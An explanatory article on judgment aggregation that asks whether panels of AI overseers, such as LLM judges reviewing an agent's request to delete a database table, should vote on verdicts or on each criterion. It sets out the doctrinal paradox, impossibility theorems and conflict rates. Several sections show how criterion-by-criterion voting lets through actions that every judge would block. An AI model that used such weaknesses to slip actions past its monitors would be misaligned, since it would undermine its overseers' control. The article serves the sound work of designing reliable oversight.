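# Should a panel of AI overseers vote on verdicts or on reasons?

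## What is the difference between voting on verdicts and voting on reasons?

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes/no judgments on connected questions into one set of judgments. It grew out of a puzzle about American appeal courts, and it applies to any body that decides cases by checking them against agreed criteria, such as a promotions committee or a prize jury. Some of these bodies are now panels of language models, which developers often use to check what other AI systems write and do. A panel can vote on the final decision, or it can vote on each of the reasons behind the decision and let a fixed rule derive the decision from those votes. The two methods can give opposite answers even when nobody on the panel has reasoned badly, which most people would not expect.

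### Three judges and a database change

An AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) looks after a company's database and asks to delete a table of old customer records. The company allows such a change only if the user authorised it (p) and it can be undone (q). Three judges review the request.

| | p: did the user authorise it? | q: is it possible to undo it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
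| Judge A | yes | yes | approve |
| Judge B | yes | no | block |
| Judge C | no | yes | block |
| Majority | yes (2–1) | yes (2–1) | block (2–1) |

Counting the votes in the verdict column blocks the change. But the panel accepts both p and q when we count those columns instead, and company policy allows a change that passes both tests to run.

A *judge*, or overseer, is a person or AI model that assesses another system's action or output. A *panel* is two or more judges whose judgments on the same case are combined into one. The *verdict*, which theorists call the conclusion, is the final judgment on the case, here approve or block. The *premises*, here p and q, are yes/no questions whose answers are reasons for or against the verdict. The *decision rule* is the agreed formula for which premises must hold for the panel to approve. In the example, the rule is "approve if and only if p and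 q". This rule is *conjunctive* because approval requires every premise to hold. Under a *disjunctive* rule, approval requires at least one premise to hold.

The two methods differ only in whether the decision rule is applied before or after the votes are counted. Under *verdict-level voting*, each judge applies the rule individually, and the panel counts the resulting verdicts. Under *premise-level voting*, the panel counts votes on each premise, then applies the rule once to the results. Theorists call these the conclusion-based and premise-based procedures, respectively.

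The *agenda* is the set of questions the panel votes on. Verdict-level voting has one question, and premise-level voting has two. Formal work uses a larger agenda. Mongin's survey chapter *Judgment Aggregation* (2018) lists eight propositions for a court case with the same structure: the two premises, the verdict, the decision rule, and the negation of each.

In the table, Judge A accepts both premises and approves, as the rule requires. Judge B thinks the deletion is irreversible and blocks it. Judge C thinks the user never authorised it and blocks it. All three have applied the policy correctly to the facts as they see them. Only the bottom row breaks the policy, and it combines three separate vote counts rather than recording any one judge's opinion.

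The two methods give different results because each premise has a different majority behind it. A and B accept p, while A and C accept q. Only A accepts both, so only one judge in three votes to approve. List and Pettit (2002) give the same explanation for their own examples in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, where each premise has a majority but less than half the group belongs to both majorities. A commenter under the forum post *Individual Rationality Needn’t Generalize to Rational Consensus* made the same point ("It's a different majority every time") and concluded that voting on premises is a mistake, because it treats "the majority" as a single person who believes both p and q. Someone replied that the example shows only that the results differ, not that either method is better.

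The reply's arithmetic is correct, but premise-level voting is still uncomfortable for the reason given in the complaint. The deletion runs even though two of the three judges would have stopped it.

When a panel votes only on verdicts, it has no collective answer if the user asks why it blocked the deletion. Judge B accepted the authorisation but objected that nobody could undo the change, while Judge C thought the change could be undone but objected to the authorisation. If the panel then votes on each point to write an explanation, it will produce a decent case for running the change it blocked. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014), a study of how hard such procedures are to compute, leaves the conclusion-based procedure out of its analysis because that procedure settles the verdict but leaves the premises open. Mongin thinks the conflict deserves to be called a paradox because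 each method has an advantage. Voting on verdicts respects the judges' final views, and voting on premises gives the group a rationale, so one would like to have both.

### From the courtroom to any group with reasons

In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager asked how a court of several judges differs from a court of one. They concluded that if each judge acts consistently from case to case, so will the court. Coherence, meaning how well a body of law fits together, does not carry over as simply from the judges to the court, because it also depends on whether the judges share an understanding of what coherence requires.

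Later writers often date the paradox to that article, but Mongin (2012) points out in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory* that it first appears in a 1992 article by Kornhauser alone. Kornhauser and Sager (1993) then treated it at length in *The One and the Many*. Their example is a breach-of-contract suit in which the defendant owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, one finds a valid contract but no breach, and one finds a breach but no valid contract. This is the same pattern as in the table above, with different labels. The defendant wins if the judges vote on the outcome but has to pay if they vote on the two issues.

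Kornhauser's 1992 article had already named this kind of case the *doctrinal paradox*. Majorities on the premises imply one verdict, while the majority on the verdict gives the other. Kornhauser and Sager did not want a case to turn on "an unconsidered choice of voting protocol". They thought neither method was always better, so they proposed that judges who notice the conflict should discuss it and hold a "metavote" on which method to use. The contract suit is a toy example. They also examined real cases, but Mongin judges those too intricate to be strikingly paradoxical, which is why the invented one became famous.

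The pattern is older than its name. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) credits earlier versions to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952. Guilbaud was rereading Condorcet, the eighteenth-century mathematician and voting theorist, who had observed that the propositions a majority chooses can be jointly inconsistent.

In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001), the philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that the problem can arise in any group that reaches judgments on the basis of reasons, not only in a court. His example is an employee-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. The employees agree to buy it if the danger is serious and the measure would work, and their votes follow the same pattern as the three judges'. Pettit described how they could each weigh the considerations privately and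 cast one vote on the proposal, or hold a meeting where the chair calls for a show of hands on each consideration and then announces what follows. He preferred the name *discursive dilemma* because the group faces a hard choice rather than a strict paradox, and he favoured reasoning at the level of the group where possible.

A year later, List and Pettit gave the problem a formal theory. They treat a judgment as either assent or dissent and set aside degrees of confidence. They also add a third question to the workplace case, which is whether the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers says yes to two of the questions and no to one, and each rejects a different question. Every premise then passes 2–1, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice. List and Pettit's main result is an impossibility theorem, which extends the problem from majority voting to every procedure that shares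 a few of its attractive properties.

Most of the literature uses "doctrinal paradox" and "discursive dilemma" as names for the same thing, but Mongin insists that they differ. The doctrinal paradox is a conflict between two methods of deciding, while the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the set of propositions that the group accepts. For example, the group might accept p, q and the rule, but reject the change. For a panel that guards a database, the conflict between methods is the more pressing worry, because the software must either run the change or refuse it.

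### AI judges, rubrics and panels

An *LLM judge* is a large language model used to evaluate an item, such as an answer. In the basic set-up defined in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the item and some context, such as instructions or a reference answer, and returns a score, a preference or a critique. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree. Older automatic metrics are fast, but they need a fixed target for comparison, which an open-ended answer does not have. A language model can apply written instructions to such an answer as many times as the budget allows. Developers use such judgments to compare models, to reward a model during training and to filter synthetic data.

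Judges cannot check some premises by reading alone. The deletion can be undone only if a working backup exists, and the agent's own log may not show whether one does. You et al. count database records among the things a judge cannot see from the supplied text, and describe a newer kind of judge that first runs its own checks, such as querying the system or re-executing a step.

A *rubric* is a written list of checks for judging an output, and each check is a *criterion*. The device comes from educational testing. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, sort rubrics by how finely they divide the question:

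- A holistic rubric asks for one overall judgment.
- An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately.
- An atomic rubric reduces each criterion to a yes/no proposition.

An atomic criterion is effectively a premise. Lists of such criteria can be long; HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that Chen and colleagues cite, uses 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians.

Some rubrics don't require every criterion to pass. In the training method of *RubricArmor* (2026), a verifier model marks each criterion pass or fail, and the reward is the fraction of criteria passed. Under that rule, the deletion would earn a full mark from Judge A and half a mark each from B and C, an average of two-thirds. Averaging the votes on each criterion first gives the same result, since p and q each get two-thirds of the votes. The conflict disappears because plain averages come out the same in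 either order. But averaging changes the policy, because a pass on one criterion now makes up for a fail on the other. That is fine for grading essays but a poor way to protect a database.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known case for panels of LLM judges. Evaluators at the time mostly relied on one large model, GPT-4, and models tend to favour their own outputs. The Cohere team instead pooled the judgments of three smaller models from different developers, Command R, Haiku and GPT-3.5. They took the majority answer when judges marked a response correct or incorrect, and the average when judges scored it from 1 to 5. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human annotators was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement. The panel also cost less than a seventh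 as much to run.

Part of that gap came from the prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to overthink, its agreement rose to 0.725. On another question set, Haiku alone narrowly beat the panel it belonged to. The argument about self-preference is better supported, since on one of their harder question sets each tested model's score was most inflated when it judged itself.

Those models are long out of date, but the practice continues. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common way to pool several LLM judges is still a simple average of their votes or probabilities. A textbook treatment, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), recommends using judges from different model families and taking a majority vote on the verdict. The benefit of the extra judges is more doubtful than it was in 2024, because models make overlapping mistakes. *Nine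 Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a nine-model panel is equivalent to about two independent votes.

### Where the count happens

Verdict-level voting is the easiest kind to build, and a system similar to the running example already exists. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) had committees of one to six open models review database queries written by other models or, sometimes, by the committee's own members. Each judge saw the request, the structure of the database and the query, and answered correct or incorrect. The committee accepted a query only if every member voted correct. Ullah and Serwadda chose this threshold, which is stricter than a majority, because a wrong acceptance is worse than a needless human review. The committee's vote does not record why a query failed, such as whether it joined the wrong tables or counted duplicates.

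Judges who grade with a rubric can still be voting on verdicts rather than reasons. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal writing at the level of a magistrate's exam, four models grade each answer against the official rubric. Each model returns one overall score from 0 to 10 with a brief justification, and the benchmark averages only the overall scores.

Premise-level voting requires a separate vote on each criterion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges rate each criterion separately, and the jury's rating is the median of theirs, which is the majority answer when there are three yes/no answers. Multi-Agent Verification, a system that You and colleagues describe, is loosely similar. It assigns different aspects of an answer to different verifiers and adds up their approvals. Because no verifier judges the whole answer, there are no individual overall verdicts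 for a premise vote to contradict.

In software, the choice comes down to a few lines of code that run after the judges have answered. If the team asks each of the three judges for p, q and a verdict, the nine answers are enough to run either count and to see when the counts conflict. A team that asks only for approve or block can't see such a conflict. Suppose Judge B had agreed with Judge C that the user never authorised the deletion and that the company could easily undo it. The verdict vote would still be 2–1 to block, but p would now fail 2–1 as well, so both methods would stop the change. A team with only the verdicts couldn't distinguish this case from the original one, where the two methods disagree.

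## When do the two methods disagree, and which one is stricter?

In the database example, voting on the premises allowed a deletion that voting on the verdict would have blocked. Under the company's rule, the opposite can't happen. If a panel of any size would approve a change by voting on verdicts, it would also approve that change by voting on p and q, however the judges read the evidence.

Suppose a majority of the judges vote to approve the change. The rule requires both p and q, so each of those judges must accept both premises. Each premise therefore has a majority, so a vote on the premises also approves the change.

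This argument requires judges to apply the rule consistently, but it works for any number of premises. It also works for a two-thirds threshold, provided the panel uses the same threshold for the premises as for the verdict. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) treats the two-premise case as too obvious to need a proof. Miyashita (2021) gives the general version in *Premise-based vs conclusion-based collective choice*. An earlier draft, *Binary Collective Choice with Multiple Premises* (2017), adds that the result needs no assumptions about probability. It holds for every possible set of votes, even when the judges copy each other's mistakes.

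### Rules with "or" in them

Under a disjunctive rule the order reverses, and premise-level voting is stricter. If most judges accept p, each of them approves for that reason alone, so the verdict also has a majority. Verdict-level voting therefore approves whenever premise-level voting does, and sometimes when it doesn't.

*Measuring Precedent in a Judicial Hierarchy* (Hitt, 2016) sets out each vote in a real example, the US Supreme Court case *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer*. A company from the District of Columbia, which is not a state, wanted to sue a Virginia business in federal court. It could do so if the Constitution already allowed such suits, or if Congress had the power to allow them. Two justices accepted the first ground, three others accepted the second, and the other four accepted neither. The first ground lost 7–2 and the second lost 6–3, but the company won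 5–4 because the Court counted votes on the outcome.

Whether a rule is conjunctive or disjunctive depends on which outcome a "yes" leads to. Suppose a panel monitors an AI agent and raises an alarm if it sees at least one of several warning signs. This rule is disjunctive for raising an alarm but conjunctive for letting the agent carry on, since every sign must be absent. Under either description, voting on verdicts is more cautious than voting on each sign because it raises more alarms.

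Miyashita also proved the converse, the "only if" part. Take a voting method in which an extra yes vote never turns approval into rejection, and in which no single judge can overrule all the others. Majority voting by three or more judges qualifies. Assume too that accepting another premise never counts against approval. Then premise-level voting approves whenever verdict-level voting does only if the decision rule is conjunctive, and the reverse order holds only if the rule is disjunctive. (A rule may ignore some of the premises and still count as either.)

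If a rule isn't conjunctive, there must be two different sets of premises that are each enough for approval, while the premises common to both are not. Suppose a bare majority of the judges splits into two camps, each accepting only the premises in one of the sets, and everyone else rejects every premise. A majority then votes to approve, but neither camp is a majority alone, so only the premises they share pass. Those aren't enough for approval, so the premise vote ends in rejection.

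Miyashita gives an example with five judges and a rule that approves if at least two of three tests are met. Three of the judges each find two tests met, a different pair each time, and the other two find none met. Every test fails 3–2, so a vote on reasons rejects, but a vote on verdicts approves 3–2. If every answer is reversed, every test passes 3–2, but the vote on verdicts rejects 3–2. Neither method is stricter under this rule, and the same is true of other rules that mix "and" with "or".

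The two methods are guaranteed to agree only in some special cases, such as when a single judge decides everything or the rule depends on a single premise. A more useful case is a conjunctive rule combined with a unanimity requirement, because both methods then require every judge to accept every premise. The committees that Ullah and Serwadda built to review database queries already required unanimity. If those judges had voted on an all-must-pass checklist instead of the whole query, the choice of method would have made no difference. But unanimity lets one mistaken judge block a good change.

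### Longer checklists make the gap wider

Safety reviews often use checklists on which every item must pass. At a given threshold, voting on each item can never be stricter than voting on the whole, and it may be far more lenient, even though it seems more rigorous. Suppose the company expands its two tests into five criteria and hires five judges, each of whom finds a fault under a different criterion. If the majority decides, every criterion passes by four votes to one, so the checklist is passed even though all five judges would have voted to fail it as a whole.

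| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | block |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | block |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | block |
| Judge 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | block |
| Judge 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | block |
| Panel | yes (4–1) | yes (4–1) | yes (4–1) | yes (4–1) | yes (4–1) | block (5–0) |

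A criterion-by-criterion vote can pass every criterion comfortably and so approve a change that no judge would have allowed. This can't happen with two criteria, because two majorities of the same panel must share at least one member, and that member would approve the change. It can happen with three, as in List and Pettit's workplace example. The margins can also grow as criteria are added. If nine judges vote on nine criteria and each judge rejects a different one, every criterion passes 8–1 even though all nine judges would reject the change.

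Raising the threshold on each criterion can still let through items that most judges would reject. In the table, even a four-fifths requirement lets every item through. Each "no" vote turns at most one judge against the item as a whole, so a majority is certain to approve the item only if the "no" votes across all criteria total less than half the number of judges. With five criteria, that guarantee requires more than 90% support on each one, and with twenty it requires more than 97.5%. When five judges vote on five criteria, three "no" votes among the 25 answers are enough for a conflict if they come from three different judges and don't all fall on the same criterion.

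### How often does the conflict occur?

These examples show that the methods can conflict, but not how often they do. The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that each judge chooses at random among the four consistent positions on p and q: accept both, only p, only q, or neither. Three judges can then answer in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways, all equally likely. A conflict requires at least two judges to accept p, at least two to accept q, and at most one to accept both. This happens only when, as in the running example, one judge accepts both premises, one accepts only p, and one accepts only q. Three judges can hold those positions in six ways, so the methods conflict in 6 of the 64 cases, or 9.4%.

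The two methods conflict more often in larger panels, and the direction result makes the rate easy to calculate. With an odd number of judges, each premise passes in half of all cases, so both pass in a quarter. That quarter includes every case in which a majority votes to approve, and the rest of it consists of the conflicts. For three judges, both premises pass in 16 of the 64 cases and a majority approves in 10, which leaves the same 6 conflicts. A randomly chosen position leads to approval only a quarter of the time, so a majority for approval almost never forms in a big panel, and the share of cases in conflict approaches 25%.

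*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) covers the case where the four positions are not equally likely. The judges still answer independently, and the chance of taking a given position is the same for every judge. Some of List's results appear below.

| Chance of accepting both / only p / only q / neither | 3 judges | 11 judges | 51 judges | 501 judges |
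|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 30% / 25% / 25% / 20% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 58.2% | 97.5% |
| 49% / 20% / 20% / 11% | 11.8% | 35.7% | 55.3% | 67.3% |
| 51% / 20% / 20% / 9% | 12.2% | 34.3% | 44.1% | 32.7% |
| 55% / 20% / 20% / 5% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 23.6% | 1.2% |
| 33% / 33% / 33% / 1% | 21.6% | 61.9% | 97.6% | about 100% |

As a panel grows, its vote shares settle close to the underlying chances. The probability of a conflict therefore tends to 1 if a judge is more likely than not to accept p, more likely than not to accept q, and less likely than not to accept both. It tends to 0 if any of these three inequalities is reversed. Equal chances are exactly on the boundary, so they give 25% instead. Near the boundary, small changes have a large effect. If a judge is more likely than not to accept each premise, raising the chance of accepting both from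 49% to 51% moves the probability of conflict in a very large panel from near 1 to near 0.

The long-run limits can mislead about small panels. With three judges, the conflict rate is six times the product of the chances of "both", "only p" and "only q", which can't exceed 22%. The 55% row gives more conflict than the 30% row at this size, even though the rate tends to 0 in the 55% row and to 1 in the 30% row as the panel grows.

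List then considered judges who are better than a coin toss on each premise and whose errors are independent. Suppose the user did authorise the deletion and it can be undone. A judge who is right about each premise 70% of the time accepts both only 49% of the time, so in a large panel the majority will almost certainly accept each premise but vote to reject the change. If accuracy is above the square root of one half, about 70.7%, each judge accepts both premises more than half the time, and the conflict disappears as the panel grows. If either premise is false, a large panel will reject that premise and both methods will block the change.

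Judges need to be much more accurate when the checklist is longer. With k criteria, the dividing line for a judge's accuracy on each criterion is the kth root of one half, which is about 87% for five criteria and 93% for ten. Length matters for small panels too. If three independent judges are each right 90% of the time on each criterion, and the action meets the whole checklist, the two methods conflict about 4% of the time with two criteria, 23% with five and 47% with ten. The verdict vote is wrong in these conflicts, but it can be the correct one when an action fails the checklist.

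### Why real panels don't answer at random

Assuming that every answer is equally likely makes counting easy but describes judges poorly. It implies that no case is ever clear and that judges learn nothing from reading the agent's log. It also wrongly implies that longer checklists make the two methods conflict less often. If every answer were a coin toss, a panel voting on each of five criteria would pass an action on all five only one time in 32, so the methods could conflict at most about 3% of the time. In practice, longer checklists lead to more conflict because competent judges pass most items but disagree about which few fail.

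On a real panel, answers are also correlated, both between judges and within each judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found that different AI judges often give the same wrong answer on a criterion. Judges who always agree can never produce a conflict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one trait affects the scores for others, in twelve AI judges of student essays. The residual correlation between traits averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. If p and q had that average correlation in the 64-case model, the conflict rate for three judges would fall from 9.4% to about 6.4%. List points out that a strong link between one judge's answers drastically reduces conflict, and a perfect link removes it.

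Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, use a less restrictive model. Judges' leanings can differ and be related in any way, and only the random noise around them has to be independent. The model covers any number of premises, any decision rule and any voting threshold. They proved that, as the panel grows, the worst-case probability of a conflict is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks like one over the square root of the number of judges, or doesn't shrink. For example, if every judge has at least a 64% chance of accepting both premises and at most a 12% chance of taking each other position, the probability of a conflict shrinks exponentially. Their theorem also settles the case of equal chances, for which List had only calculated values. It doesn't show which leanings real judges have, and Liu and Xia note that data are scarce because the classic applications,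 such as courts, are infrequent and private.

Hitt counted conflicts in the Supreme Court. Law students read decisions that showed signs of a split over reasons, and confirmed 146 between 1946 and 2010 in which a majority backed the outcome but rejected every rationale for it. Hitt's statistical analysis covers 7,417 precedents, so the rate is roughly 2%, while nine judges answering two questions at random would conflict about 20% of the time. The comparison is loose because many cases depend on a single question and can't produce a conflict, and because the students read only decisions that Hitt's screening had picked out, so they may have missed some. The rate was higher, about 11%, among decisions that struck down an act of Congress as unconstitutional.

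A low average rate of conflict is a poor guide for a team that picks its judges for their differences. If one judge is strict about security, another about privacy and a third about backups, their objections will tend to fall on different criteria, and that pattern makes the two methods disagree. Votes in large groups can be divided in the same way. List cites a study of three environmental measures on the 1990 California ballot, in which fewer than 6% of the sampled voters supported the winning combination of results.

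## Why can no cleverer voting rule remove the conflict?

The impossibility theorem that List and Pettit proved in 2002 shows that no voting rule, even one nobody has thought of yet, can guarantee that a panel won't contradict itself unless the team gives up something that majority voting offers. This holds, for example, if the team requires two-thirds support for every claim or accepts a claim only when nobody objects.

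### The theorem and its proof

Take a panel of two or more judges who give their views on p, on q, and on whether both hold. Under the company's policy, "both" amounts to approving the database change and "not both" amounts to blocking it. List and Pettit looked for a voting rule that meets these conditions:

- Any consistent opinions are allowed. The rule gives a result for every combination of answers, provided that each judge's own answers are complete and consistent (universal domain).
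- Judges count equally, so swapping two judges' answers changes nothing (anonymity).
- The panel's answer to a question depends only on the votes on that question, and the same votes lead to the same answer whatever the question is (systematicity).
- The panel's answers are complete and consistent. It accepts each claim or its negation, never both, and it accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

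Majority voting by an odd number of judges meets every condition except consistency. Requiring two-thirds, requiring unanimity, and always siding with the minority also treat all judges alike and all questions alike. The theorem is that no rule meets all four conditions, and the three judges from the running example are enough to prove it.

| | p | q | not both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | no |
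| Judge B | yes | no | yes |
| Judge C | no | yes | yes |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Because judges count equally, only the number of supporters matters. The claims "p", "q", and "p and q are not both true" have two supporters each, and the rule treats all claims alike, so the panel must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it must accept that p and q are both true, because completeness requires it to accept either a claim or its negation. It would then accept a claim that implies p while rejecting p.

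A cleverer formula doesn't help because the argument holds whatever the rule does with two votes out of three. It extends to any larger odd panel by adding judges in pairs, one who accepts both p and q and one who accepts neither, since each pair adds one supporter to every column. The conflict is simpler to show for even-sized panels. Half the judges can say "both" while the other half say "not both", and the rule must accept both of these contradictory claims or neither.

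The third condition is the easiest to attack. List and Pettit concede that it is demanding, and Mongin argues that its only merit is technical convenience. It treats "the user authorised this" the same way as "block the change", although the authorisation is a reason for the verdict and not the other way round. Mongin's objection seems right, and it makes the 2002 theorem less alarming than it first looks. The more worrying results came later, when other theorists kept question-by-question voting but dropped the requirement to treat every question the same way.

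### Which sets of questions cause the trouble?

The later theorems classify agendas by their contradictions. A set of claims is *minimally inconsistent* if the claims can't all be true but dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. In the running example, "p", "q" and "block" form such a set once the policy is fixed. In his review *The theory of judgment aggregation* (2009), List explains that majority voting is guaranteed to give consistent results exactly when no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has three or more members. Two claims that contradict each other can't both win a majority, because any two majorities share at least one judge, who would have to believe both.

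A panel can have the same problem when it ranks things, even without any premises or verdicts. Suppose three judges rank three chatbot answers from best to worst. One ranks them x, y, z, another y, z, x, and the third z, x, y. Majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so the panel has no best answer. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, which the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 generalised to other ways of combining rankings. Mongin describes how theorists have since derived Arrow's result from theorems about judgments.

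Suppose now that the panel still settles each question by the votes on that question alone, but may use a different threshold for each. Mongin's review presents the central theorem for this case, which Dokow and Holzman proved by building on work by Nehring and Puppe. It applies to agendas whose claims are so tightly linked that a chain of inferences leads from any claim to any other, even to its own negation, with the help of other claims on the agenda at each step. (The theorem also requires a mild technical condition, that negating two members of some minimally inconsistent set makes the set consistent.) If the panel must also respect unanimous answers, the only possible rule on such an agenda is a dictatorship, which copies one judge's answers on everything.

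This applies to the database panel only if the judges also vote on the company's policy. If "approve if and only if p and q" is on the ballot, the claims are linked tightly enough for the result to hold, and the only rule left is dictatorship. If the policy is fixed, the links run only one way. A judge who accepts p and thinks the change should be blocked must reject q, but no chain of inferences leads from rejecting a claim to accepting one.

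That gap allows a rule that Mongin describes. The panel answers yes to p, to q or to approval only if every judge does, and otherwise answers no. The results are always consistent, because if all the judges accept both p and q, they all approve. Ullah and Serwadda built committees of query reviewers that already reached their verdicts this way. But with the three judges from the example, the panel would record that the user did not authorise the deletion and that nobody can undo it, even though no judge holds both opinions.

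The rule also lets any judge veto any yes. Nehring and Puppe proved that some veto of this kind is unavoidable. If a rule decides p, q and approval separately, can produce every consistent set of answers, and never lets extra support hurt a claim, then at least one judge can alone stop the panel from accepting at least one claim. Keeping the policy off the ballot lets a team avoid outright dictatorship, but some judge will still have a veto if the panel votes question by question.

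Hedged answers do not always loosen the links between questions enough to prevent the conflict. In *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments*, Nagai and Ono (2026) studied panels that judge whether a claim must hold or may hold, but never whether it simply holds. They found that dictatorship still results even when every question on the agenda is built from a single claim by adding layers of "necessarily". Their proof relies on special models in which the possible situations form a cycle, so we can infer little from it about an ordinary review form.

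### Scores run into the same problem

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) proved that the conflict remains when panels give scores, as many do, even though numbers seem to leave more room for compromise than yes and no. In the paper's example, three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP, and all agree that GDP is the product of the other two.

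| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP estimate (billion euros) | Productivity × employment (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

Each expert's arithmetic is correct, but the panel's is wrong whether it takes medians or averages. Dietrich and List's Theorem 1 extends this to every rule that meets six conditions:

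1. The rule works for any combination of consistent estimates.
2. The panel's estimates are consistent.
3. Judges count equally.
4. If the panel splits into two camps, each with its own complete set of estimates, and one camp's set wins, that camp would still win if the two camps swapped sets.
5. The panel's estimate of a quantity depends only on the judges' estimates of that quantity.
6. If a judge switches to the panel's own estimates, the panel's estimates stay the same.

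No rule meets all six conditions if the agenda contains three or more values that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. For example, productivity of 106, employment of 26 and GDP of 2,900 cannot all be true, but any two of them can. Unlike the 2002 theorem, this one also covers panels that take the median for one quantity and use another method for the next. It applies to yes/no questions too, where the fourth condition excludes the rule that the answer is "no" unless the judges unanimously say "yes". Under that rule, two judges out of three get their way if they vote "no" but not if they vote "yes".

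The median fails only the consistency condition, while averaging also fails the sixth. If half the judges say 10 and half say 20, the average is 15, but it rises if one judge moves from 10 to 15. Dietrich and List consider the last two conditions the most open to challenge. A panel estimating GDP has no clear reason to ignore its members' views on productivity and employment.

A risk score defined as probability times severity has the same form. Suppose the company allows a change if the expected loss is below $7,000. Judge A sees a 10% chance of losing $95,000, Judge B a 30% chance of losing $25,000, and Judge C a 20% chance of losing $30,000. Their scores are $9,500, $7,500 and $6,000, with a median of $7,500, so the panel blocks the change. If the panel instead multiplies the median probability by the median loss, it gets 20% of $30,000, which is $6,000, and allows the change. With averages,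 combining the inputs first gives the higher figure: the average probability times the average loss is $10,000, while the judges' scores average about $7,670.

If the score is purely a product, the panel can make the two calculations agree by using geometric means, which for three judges means multiplying their three numbers and taking the cube root. The geometric mean of the probabilities times the geometric mean of the losses always equals the geometric mean of the scores, here about $7,530. This method gives up only the sixth condition. But one judge who enters a probability of zero reduces the panel's risk score to zero, and the two calculations no longer agree if the company adds a fixed clean-up cost to the formula.

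### Voting on the premises, or in a fixed order

A working panel has to drop at least one condition, and premise-level voting drops the requirement that the votes on each question decide that question. The panel can then approve a change that every judge would block, as in the five-judge checklist.

A natural safeguard is to let a unanimous verdict stand. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) shows when premise voting can respect every unanimous judgment on the other questions. If the premises are linked closely enough, through each other or through the rest of the agenda, the only method that can do this is one that copies a single judge's answers on the premises. The criteria in a plain all-must-pass checklist are not linked that closely, and the team can protect unanimous verdicts by raising the threshold so that each of the k criteria needs more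 than (k − 1)/k support. If every judge wants to block, each has rejected at least one criterion, so some criterion has "no" votes from at least 1/k of the judges and fails. With five criteria, the threshold is above four-fifths, which in a panel of five means unanimity.

Premise voting also assumes that everyone knows which claims are the premises. In the database example, a written policy specifies them. In other cases, a judge may be more certain that an action is wrong than of any particular reason against it, and will then reason backwards from the verdict to the premises. List and Pettit point out that no independent test shows which direction is right.

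The panel can instead put all its questions in a fixed order and take a majority vote on each in turn. When a majority would contradict what the panel has already accepted, the earlier answers prevail. List calls this a sequential priority rule, and premise voting is the version that puts the premises first. With the three judges, the order p, q, verdict leads to approval. If the verdict comes first, the panel blocks the change, and the order of the remaining questions then determines its explanation:

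- With the order verdict, p, q, the panel finds that the user authorised the deletion but that nobody can undo it.
- With the order verdict, q, p, it finds that the company can undo the deletion but that the user never authorised it.

Both explanations overrule a majority, and neither has a better claim to be the panel's view. List notes that deciding questions in a set order can be reasonable when some have priority over others, as constitutional questions do over ordinary law. The order also gives power to whoever chooses it.

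Groups often end up with such an order by accident, because their questions arrive one at a time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, in June to raise defence spending, and in September on whether to cut other spending. The first two votes largely settle the third, unless the party reverses one of them. A panel that treats its past rulings as precedents is in the same position. Someone also has to check each new answer against all the earlier ones. Nagai and Ono apply Peleg and Zamir's sequential majority procedure to their "must" and "may" judgments, and identify this check as the bottleneck.

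### Choosing the closest consistent answer

*Distance-based rules* avoid ranking the questions. The panel considers every consistent set of answers, adds up how many answers the judges would have to change to match it, and picks the set with the lowest total. If the policy is fixed and the agenda is p, q and the verdict, there are four consistent sets.

| Panel's answers | Changes for Judge A | Changes for Judge B | Changes for Judge C | Total |
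|---|---|---|---|---|
| p yes, q yes, approve | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p yes, q no, block | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| p no, q yes, block | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| p no, q no, block | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The result is a three-way tie between the judges' own opinions, one of which approves the change while two block it. Blocking in a tie as a precaution would settle the verdict, but the panel still could not say which test the change had failed.

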